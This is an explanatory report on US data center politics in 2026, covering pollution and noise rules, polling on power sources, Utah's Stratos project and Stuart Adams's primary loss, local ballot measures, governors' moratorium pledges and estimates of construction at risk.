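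The federal Clean Air Act generally requires a developer to get a permit, usually from a state agency, before building a large gas plant. If the plant could emit more than a set number of tons a year, regulators treat it as a "major source" and require the best available pollution controls. Developers can stay below the threshold by installing controls voluntarily or accepting a limit on operating hours. A permit limits pollution but still allows some, so a company that promises only to follow the law offers its neighbors no protection beyond what the law already requires.

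Most data centers also keep diesel generators for power failures. The generators pollute the air but normally run only for tests and emergencies. Running them to supply the grid during shortages, as the Ratepayer Protection Pledge proposes, would increase exhaust nearby. Batteries would avoid that, though they run down during a long outage.

### Noise and land

Cooling fans make noise day and night, and generators add to it. Companies can buy quieter equipment, build sound barriers or leave more space around the site. Dry cooling saves water but usually needs more fans, which can make a data center louder.

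Moving a data center farther away reduces its noise only modestly. In open air, sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Increasing the distance from 1,500 feet, the minimum that Oregon's advisers proposed, to the 2,500 feet in Khanna's resolution would cut the noise by about 4 decibels, which is noticeable. Larger setbacks also take up more land.

Clean power can take up far more land. The developer of the Stratos project in Utah has proposed a 3,000-acre solar field beside a 7.5-gigawatt data center, according to Fast Company's *Kevin O'Leary believes his 10,000-acre data center can be 'beautiful'*. If each megawatt of solar capacity takes about 7 acres and the panels average a quarter of their maximum output, the field would supply a little over 100 megawatts, less than 2% of what the data center would need at full power.

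### How the power source changes survey answers

Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, had two polling firms ask about data centers and clean energy. Global Strategy Group surveyed 1,003 registered voters online from 9 to 19 April 2026 and did extra interviews with certain groups. Blue Rose Research ran the winter online survey of 5,428 people, which found that respondents trusted governors more than Congress, and weighted its results to match the national electorate. The table gives support minus opposition, in percentage points, from Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) and the Blue Rose memo that Climate Power published.

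| Power source | Global Strategy Group, data center in own community | Blue Rose Research, data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Not specified | −9 | Not comparable |
| Clean energy | +31 | +25 |
| New wind and solar | +39 | Not reported |
| Fossil fuels | Not reported | −16 |
| New diesel or gas generators beside the data center | −18 | Not reported |
| New coal plants | −21 | Not reported |

On-site generators were almost as unpopular as coal plants. A company that builds its own gas plant to avoid raising household bills would be choosing one of the least popular power sources in the survey.

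The gap between clean and fossil power in the Blue Rose survey is 41 points, which about a fifth of voters could produce by switching from opposition to support, since each percentage point of voters who switch changes the margin by two points. Neither memo reports whether the firm split its sample at random, so the order of the questions may have widened the gaps.

In Global Strategy Group's survey, clean energy also improved opinions on subjects it might not affect. For example, the share of respondents who expected a data center to have a positive effect or no effect on their utility bills rose from 35% to 53%. Some respondents may simply have formed a better impression of the whole project.

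The firm also released the results for a second sponsor, the climate coalition America Is All In, in Global Strategy Group's *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026). Both memos describe the same survey, so they should not count as separate evidence. Both sponsors had an interest in the result, but the contrast is large enough that the power source probably matters to many voters. Neither firm reported how the power source affects support for a moratorium.

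### What Stratos planned, and who approved it

The developer of the Stratos project in Utah, O'Leary Digital, made environmental concessions under pressure. O'Leary Digital is the company of Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*. The state authority MIDA, chaired by Stuart Adams, the Republican president of the Utah Senate, approved the project on 24 April 2026. KPCW's *MIDA, ‘Shark Tank’ Kevin O’Leary announce new data center project area* (2026) reports that the plan covered 40,000 acres of private land in Box Elder County.

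The county's commissioners voted unanimously on 4 May to let the project proceed, while a crowd protested at the fairgrounds, according to Fortune's Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Thousands of people had filed formal protests against an application for the project's water. The applicant withdrew it that week but was not giving up, Cabrera (2026) reported in *Company withdraws its bid for data center water*.

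Two polls measured opinion before O'Leary made any concessions. Morning Consult surveyed 802 Utah voters from 15 to 18 May and found 53% against the project and 30% in favor. Among Republicans, 45% were in favor and 36% against, according to KSL's *New poll shows Utahns have soured on Box Elder data center*. Change Research surveyed 513 registered voters in Box Elder County from 28 to 30 May for an opponents' group and its partner, Stewardship Utah. KSL's *Box Elder County poll finds that large majority, 71% of respondents, oppose* reports that 71% opposed the project and 74% disapproved of how officials had approved it.

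### What O'Leary agreed to

Adams published a list of demands on 1 June, before a 23 June Republican primary in which he faced two challengers. The Utah Senate's *President Adams Calls for 75% Reduction in Proposed Data Center Project Area* (2026) says he wanted the project area cut from 40,000 acres to about 10,000. He also wanted water-saving technology, treatment of any excess water for the Great Salt Lake, protected land, independent environmental studies and a public website for the permits.

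O'Leary first refused to back down, then agreed on 4 June to remove about 20,000 acres from the Stratos data center site (Cabrera, 2026, *O’Leary agrees to cut Stratos data center area in half*). Most of that land was around Locomotive Springs, a wetland for waterfowl. But in the Utah Senate's *O’Leary Concedes to President Adams’ Demands* (2026), Adams announced that O'Leary had accepted all his conditions and cut the project's "overall effective size" by 75%.

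Adams reached that figure by counting only the land for the data center campus, which O'Leary now expected to cover 10,000 acres or less, according to Banta (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary to scale back Utah project*. But while the site was still 40,000 acres, O'Leary had told Fast Company that the data center itself would cover only 10,000. The concession protected land around the campus without clearly making the campus smaller. Later documents show what else changed:

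| | Before 4 June | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Project area | 40,000 acres | About 20,000 acres |
| Data center campus | 10,000 acres | 10,000 acres or less |
| Power in the first phase | 3 gigawatts in the April agreement, 1 gigawatt in a May report | 1.5 gigawatts |
| Power in the long run | Up to 9 gigawatts | Up to 9 gigawatts |
| Water per year at full size | 619 million gallons | About 320 million gallons |

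The October application for water rights still included 7.5 gigawatts of gas-fired generation. A gas plant emits roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so running that much capacity all year would release about 26 million metric tons. O'Leary Digital says it will add other sources of power over time.

### Adams's defeat

Adams lost the primary 19 days after O'Leary agreed to his demands. On election night Stephanie Hollist had 43% of the vote, Adams 35% and Braden Hess 22%, according to FOX 13, a Salt Lake City television station. Two Box Elder commissioners who had voted for the project also lost.

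Stratos was probably decisive in Adams's race. Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, told KUER that the primary would almost certainly not have been competitive without it (*Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary*, 2026). KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* also describes anger over redistricting and claims that Adams had helped influence a law inspired by a criminal case against his step-granddaughter. Conservative and liberal groups were campaigning against him too. Elsewhere in Utah, an Iron County commissioner narrowly won despite endorsing a data center (Axios Salt Lake City, 2026).

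Adams lost despite the concessions, but his defeat doesn't show whether they reduced opposition to the data center. Voters could have welcomed the smaller site and still punished him for approving the larger one. The deal also did little to address the most common complaint in the May county poll, which was how officials had approved the project. To measure the concessions' effect, a pollster would have had to repeat that poll after 4 June. David Garbett of Stewardship Utah predicted that the smaller site would not change the results, but his group opposes the project.

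### The dispute over water since the primary

Much of the public debate had died down by 1 October, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*, although three lawsuits continued. O'Leary Digital then filed its new water application. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026) reports that opponents had lodged more than 900 formal protests, signed by thousands of people, by the 1 December deadline. Some protests used text copied from activist apps, so the count is a poor measure of public opinion, but organized opposition had clearly continued despite the concessions.

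The company says it will consume no new water because the project would replace farm irrigation and recycle 90% of the water in its cooling and power systems. Critics object that the project would convert a seasonal farm water right to year-round industrial use. The change matters because some irrigation water soaks back into the ground, while water that evaporates in a cooling system is lost to the basin. The state's wildlife agency filed a protest, warning that the change appeared to enlarge the water right and could harm wildlife during the drought. A neighboring landowner told Utah News Dispatch that Locomotive Springs already produces only a fraction of its former flow because of drought and farm pumping (*Utah protesters want more sunlight on data center plan*, 2026).

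The ecologist Ben Abbott doubts that the project can generate so much power with so little water, and he told KSL that the application does not explain how it would (*Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*). If the plant ran at full power all year, 320 million gallons would be about 0.02 liters per kilowatt-hour. That is a sixth of Amazon's rate, and it would have to cover the power plant as well as the data center. Dry cooling throughout might make this possible, but it would use more electricity and therefore more gas.

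Utah's state engineer can take up to 18 months to decide on the application, and O'Leary Digital still needs other permits before it can build. The company says the finished project will consume less than 900,000 gallons a day on average. A new Utah law on data center water use will require the company to report its withdrawals every year, so residents could check that figure once the data center is running.

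## What voters and governments did after the poll

On 3 November 2026, 19 days after Semafor published its poll, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They favored new limits or requirements in 40, according to the final tally in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) lists the other states as California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin.

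Other counts differ slightly. *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (Merino, 2026), published in October, also counted 41 measures, but in only eight states. The firm Redbud Consulting listed 44 just before the election (Common Dreams, 2026) and at least 45 afterward (The Straits Times, *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*). The counts may differ partly because some places voted on several questions at once, such as Wilmington, Ohio, which had four. The trackers agree that the town of Harwood, North Dakota, was the only exception.

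Most results were lopsided. The political scientist Barbara Trish puts the average margin at 49 percentage points, or roughly 75% to 25%, in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026). Republican Edgewater, Florida, and Democratic Alhambra, California, both voted for bans. The 75% average is close to the 71% who told Heatmap's pollster in October that they would oppose a data center near their home, so people seem to answer that question sincerely.

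### What the measures would do

Many of the measures stop short of a complete ban. Some apply only to data centers above a certain size, usually 25 megawatts, and others last for as little as 180 days. Several of those in Illinois were advisory. The Ohio results in the table come from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Gioino's *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (2026), Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Boulder City's comes from Heath's *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?*

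| Place | What the majority chose | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio | Financial guarantees and noise limits for developers who want tax breaks | 87% |
| Trenton, Ohio | A ban above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Wilmington, Ohio | To reject four zoning changes that would have allowed data centers | About 80% on each |
| Sunbury, Ohio | A ban above 25 megawatts | 79% |
| Urbana, Ohio | A ban above 7.5 megawatts | 76% |
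| Boulder City, Nevada | To keep data centers off city-owned land | 71% |
| Piqua, Ohio | A ban above 25 megawatts | About two-thirds |
| Grove City, Ohio | A public vote on each very large project | 55% |

Emporia, Kansas, adopted a ten-year moratorium on data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts or use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. At Amazon's average rate of water use, a 100-megawatt data center would use about 77,000 gallons a day, which is below the water limit. But it would draw ten times the power limit, so promising to use less water would not allow it to be built. The moratorium may not last, because the city is waiting for a court to rule on whether the vote was legal, according to Holzman's *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers*.

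### Trenton and Urbana, where voters had an offer in front of them

Trenton is a small city between Cincinnati and Dayton. The developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data center for Amazon in its industrial park, and the city had tried to annex 600 acres for a second, 1,000-megawatt Amazon project. Neighbors gathered signatures for a charter amendment to ban anything above 25 megawatts, and the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the city had to let people vote on it.

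City leaders then proposed a package of benefits that residents would get only if they rejected the ban and both projects went ahead. It included a freeze until 2035 on new tax levies for streets, police and emergency services, according to WVXU's *Data centers are on the ballot in Trenton* (2026). The city also offered a year without its general fund property tax, 30% off YMCA memberships and millions of dollars for the schools. Prologis and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce helped fund a campaign against the ban, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). The ban passed with 80% of the vote.

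Nobody measured support for the ban before the city announced the package, so the package may have changed some minds. But it would have had to move support by 30 points to change the result. Its main benefits also differed from the commitments in Semafor's poll. They would have cut taxes and funded schools, while the ban's supporters worried about pollution, noise and utility bills. Some residents also objected that the city had tied the money to how they voted.

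The vote may not stop the first data center. Prologis says the vote does not affect the project, according to WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*. Nick Owens, a lawyer whose group Conserve Ohio helped with the campaign, replies that Prologis has done only site work and may not have the "vested rights" that would let it finish under the old rules. Ohio's courts have not settled when a project of this size gains those rights.

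In Urbana, the developer Thor Equities offered to pay the city $50 million in stages if it could build its planned data center, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). The offer was meant to settle a lawsuit Thor had filed in June over zoning changes and a moratorium that blocked the project. Urbana has about 11,000 people, so the offer comes to around $4,500 each, although the money would go to the city. If Urbana loses the case, it could owe more than $100 million. Three-quarters of voters still chose the ban. It is unclear whether the ban applies to Thor's project, so some of them may have wanted to keep out future developers while expecting the city to settle with Thor.

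### Why Harwood voted the other way

Harwood's measure would have made the town hold public hearings before it approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget, and about three-quarters of voters rejected it. The vote did not decide whether to allow a data center, and Applied Digital had already been building one there for about a year. Construction had started less than a month after the town's 800 or so residents found out about the project.

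The mayor and the local chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure. Councilman Chris Higgins told The Straits Times that Applied Digital might have responded by taking its site, and the tax revenue, out of the town's boundaries. He wanted the town to gain something from a project that would go ahead anyway. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for hearings, complained that the town's description of the measure on the ballot was so unfavorable that he would have voted no himself.

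The industry's one win came in a town that could no longer prevent the data center and stood to lose money by antagonizing its owner. The result is therefore poor evidence that voters elsewhere would welcome a data center in return for tax revenue.

### Conditions on the ballot

Perry's measure came closest to the conditions in Semafor's poll because it covered both costs and noise. But voters in Perry could choose only between the measure's conditions and no new ones. People who wanted to ban data centers and people who wanted them built responsibly both had reason to vote yes, which helps explain the 87%.

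Grove City's measure requires a public vote on any project that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Gioino sees it and Perry's measure as signs that voters want to limit data centers rather than ban them. That interpretation fits the measures themselves, many of which allow smaller data centers. It fits less well for the large AI campuses that companies most want to build, because a 25-megawatt cap rules those out whatever the company promises.

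In McCracken County, Kentucky, both candidates for the county's top office supported a large data center. George Bray, an independent, wanted the developer to sign a community benefits agreement. Craig Clymer, the Republican incumbent, had welcomed the project without one. Clymer won with more than 12,000 votes to Bray's roughly 7,600. The county is strongly Republican, so party probably mattered more than the agreement.

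None of the local measures was statewide, and none gave voters a choice between a moratorium and a data center that met conditions. A town's vote to keep out a particular project cannot show how many people would give up a statewide moratorium in return for commitments.

The towns were also unusual. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which need organized opponents to collect signatures, and many towns already had a project to oppose. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University in October found that 57% of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions and caps on the size of large data centers. At least 76% of voters in the Ohio towns of Trenton, Sunbury and Urbana voted for them. Part of the gap may come from people who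 told the pollster they were undecided, but some of it probably reflects which towns held a vote.

Statewide votes may come later. Conserve Ohio wants to put a constitutional amendment banning data centers above 25 megawatts on the 2027 ballot. In Massachusetts, campaigners have filed an initiative for November 2028 whose conditions include a drought contingency plan, according to Ballotpedia. A vote on that initiative would be closer to the question in Semafor's poll, but voters would still not be choosing between conditions and a moratorium.

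### What the new governors had promised

Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with candidates who wanted to pause data centers. None of the three promised a permanent ban:

- **Texas:** Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes protections. She also wanted stricter rules on water and power and an end to the industry's tax breaks, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026) reports.
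- **Ohio:** Amy Acton called for a pause until the state had dealt with requirements on energy, environmental standards and agreements with communities, according to Clark's *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (2026).
- **Georgia:** Keisha Lance Bottoms called for a statewide pause while the state assessed how the industry affects communities, according to Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums. They Own The Narrative* (2026).

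Hinojosa and Acton offered voters a moratorium that would end once guardrails existed, a combination few pollsters had tested. Bottoms tied her pause to a study, so it was less clear what companies would have to do to end it.

Their Republican opponents had moved toward the same position. Abbott had frozen grid connections and environmental permits in Texas by the time people voted. In Ohio, Vivek Ramaswamy opposed property tax breaks and wanted data centers to provide their own energy, and Gioino reports that Ramaswamy had also pledged a moratorium until the legislature acted. Neither state had a candidate who wanted conditions without any halt, so the results don't show whether voters would have preferred conditions alone to a halt.

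Nevada's race came a little closer to offering voters that choice. Governor Joe Lombardo, a Republican who had once supported data centers wholeheartedly, called for guardrails on bills and water over the summer. In September he tightened the requirements for data center tax breaks. His opponent, Aaron Ford, promised to pause all new tax breaks but not construction. Ford won by nearly 8 points. David Damore, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told Heath that Lombardo's order probably came too late to change how people saw him.

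### How much the issue counted

Democrats did well almost everywhere, so it is hard to attribute any one victory to the issue of data centers. They took both houses of Congress, and NBC News projected that they would hold 258 House seats. They also won at least 22 of the 36 races for governor, according to Gil's *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had been at least a major factor in how they chose a House candidate, including 23% who called them crucial. The issue ranked last of the five NBC asked about, with government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%, Broadband Breakfast reports.

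Even NBC's 56% may be too high. TrueDot got a similar 57% with a direct question, but only 33% when it changed the wording. NBC also asked about AI and data centers together, so some of those respondents may have been thinking about jobs or AI safety. But many people who put the cost of living first may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

Local results suggest that people mostly voted on data centers separately from candidates. A Heatmap analysis found that communities fighting data centers largely kept voting for the same parties as before. In Conneaut, Ohio, about two-thirds of voters backed a local moratorium, but the vote for governor was split. Boulder City's voters kept data centers off city land but re-elected a mayor who had been open to one, who won about 77% of the vote. A city council candidate who had built his campaign on opposing data centers finished third in a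 race for two seats.

There were exceptions. Piqua's voters recalled three city commissioners after the commission approved a $1 billion Meta data center through an emergency vote that skipped the usual three readings. In Nevada's exit poll, the quarter of voters who called data centers crucial backed Ford by more than two to one. Damore thinks most of them already leaned Democratic.

The swing to the Democrats explains the ballot measures less well, since the measures passed in Republican towns too. Local officials who allow a data center therefore have some reason to fear a referendum on it, but usually less reason to fear losing their seats.

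### What companies offered after the election

Two days after the election, OpenAI published a National Community Compact that includes both commitments in Semafor's poll. OpenAI promised to pay for the electricity and grid infrastructure of its data centers and to cut their power use at peak times. It would also post financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other customers do not pay if it cancels a project. For the local environment, it promised a water plan for each site, low-water cooling where possible, and published figures on water and electricity use.

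OpenAI also answered the complaint about secrecy by promising to largely stop signing non-disclosure agreements with public officials. It said it would show residents its construction plans and their likely effects on traffic, noise and lighting. The compact was the start of a campaign to persuade communities that data centers benefit them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said one site in southern Ohio would create 2,500 long-term jobs paying an average of $80,000 a year.

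OpenAI had been working on these policies since August, so the election did not prompt them, though it may have affected when they came out. They cover only future data centers that OpenAI owns and operates. Partners such as Oracle build and own much of the infrastructure it uses, and a town hosting one of their data centers would need a separate commitment from them. A month later, BAAJA, the federal permitting law, made much of the promise on grid costs mandatory for new data centers. The commitments on water, noise and transparency are still voluntary, although OpenAI also asked governments to write rules on transparency and on who pays for electricity.

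An industry group, Infrastructure for America, responded to the election with a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment and strain on local power and water. Others suggested paying residents directly. President Trump called for cash payments to communities that accept data centers, and Steve Haro, a lobbyist who used to work for Senator Heinrich, proposed sending neighbors $300 a year toward their utility bills. At that rate, residents would need about 33 years to collect $10,000, the median one-time rebate that opponents named in the National Security Institute's survey.

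Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC allied with the Democrats, expects voters to dislike such offers. After the election it sent every Democratic office in Congress a memo urging them to make AI and data centers central to their message. Participants in its focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa had brought up Trump's payments unprompted. People "don't want to be bribed to accept the acceleration of AI in their lives", the group's Shaunna Thomas said in Holzman's *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*. They wanted limits on the companies' power first.

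This fits the votes in Trenton and Urbana, where large sums did not prevent a ban. But Guardrails Alliance campaigns for AI rules, and focus groups cannot measure how many voters share the participants' views. Thomas also said that participants had mixed views of specific policies. Her account helps explain why a payment might offend people, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would accept a company that paid its own costs.

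### How much construction is at risk

The day after the election, shares in the data center company CoreWeave fell almost 10%. OpenAI's leaders discussed whether to lower their expectations for the next year's capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, said that 25% to 35% of the next year's construction could be at risk.

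Goldman Sachs estimated that the states where Democrats were likely to add restrictions hold about 45% of the country's planned data center capacity, with about 25% in Texas alone. The 45% is all the capacity planned in those states, not a forecast of how much they would block. According to CNA's *Goldman says US data center boom through 2028 will lift power*, the bank said on 24 November that strong growth would probably continue through 2028, when another 52 gigawatts could open, though new policies might slow it somewhat.

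In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), the consulting firm Rystad Energy estimates that a new pause in Texas would delay about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity if it lasted until new rules took effect in September 2027. That is 2.5% of the 121 gigawatts Rystad expects the country to add from 2027 to 2030, and it expects most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030 anyway. If states kept their pauses for another year, the delay would exceed 10 gigawatts.

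The effect is small because most moratoriums exempt projects that are already approved. Only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad expects to open still needs approval. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, similarly found that about three-quarters of the capacity due in the 20 largest states in 2027 was already under construction. They considered the capacity due in 2028 much less secure because most of those projects had not broken ground, and they called a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk.

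Rystad expects conditions to matter longer than pauses. From January, Virginia will require large data centers to sign 14-year contracts and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $750 million for a 500-megawatt project. Developers who are unsure they will build can't easily commit that much. AEP Ohio cut its forecast of large-customer demand from 30 gigawatts to 13 after its tariff took effect. Strict financial conditions might therefore do more than a one-year halt for people who support a moratorium because they want fewer data centers.

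### What the states have done since

Texas had resumed environmental permits by the time Rystad published its estimate, but Hinojosa plans a new pause from 19 January. It would last until lawmakers pass protections in a session that ends on 31 May. The plan gives some developers a reason to apply early for stormwater permits so they can clear land before the pause begins. ERCOT's freeze on new grid connections was still in force in early December. Its audit was due on the 10th, and the state's utility regulators were due to meet on the 17th.

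Conserve Ohio asked the state's outgoing legislature for a 12-month moratorium. Pennsylvania's election may matter more for guardrails. Democrats won the governor's office and control of both chambers of the legislature, so Republican leaders in the state Senate will lose the power to block a vote on Shapiro's proposed statute. If it passes, developers will no longer be able to refuse his conditions and wait longer for a permit instead.

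Pulaski County, Arkansas, which includes Little Rock, considered a one-year moratorium but instead required data centers to get a special permit and follow new rules on energy and transmission. Shortly before the election, the developers of a project by the company AVAIO sued the county in federal court over these requirements, accusing its lawmakers of giving in to candidates who campaigned against data centers. Wendell Griffen, the main candidate they named, then won a seat on the county's legislative body.
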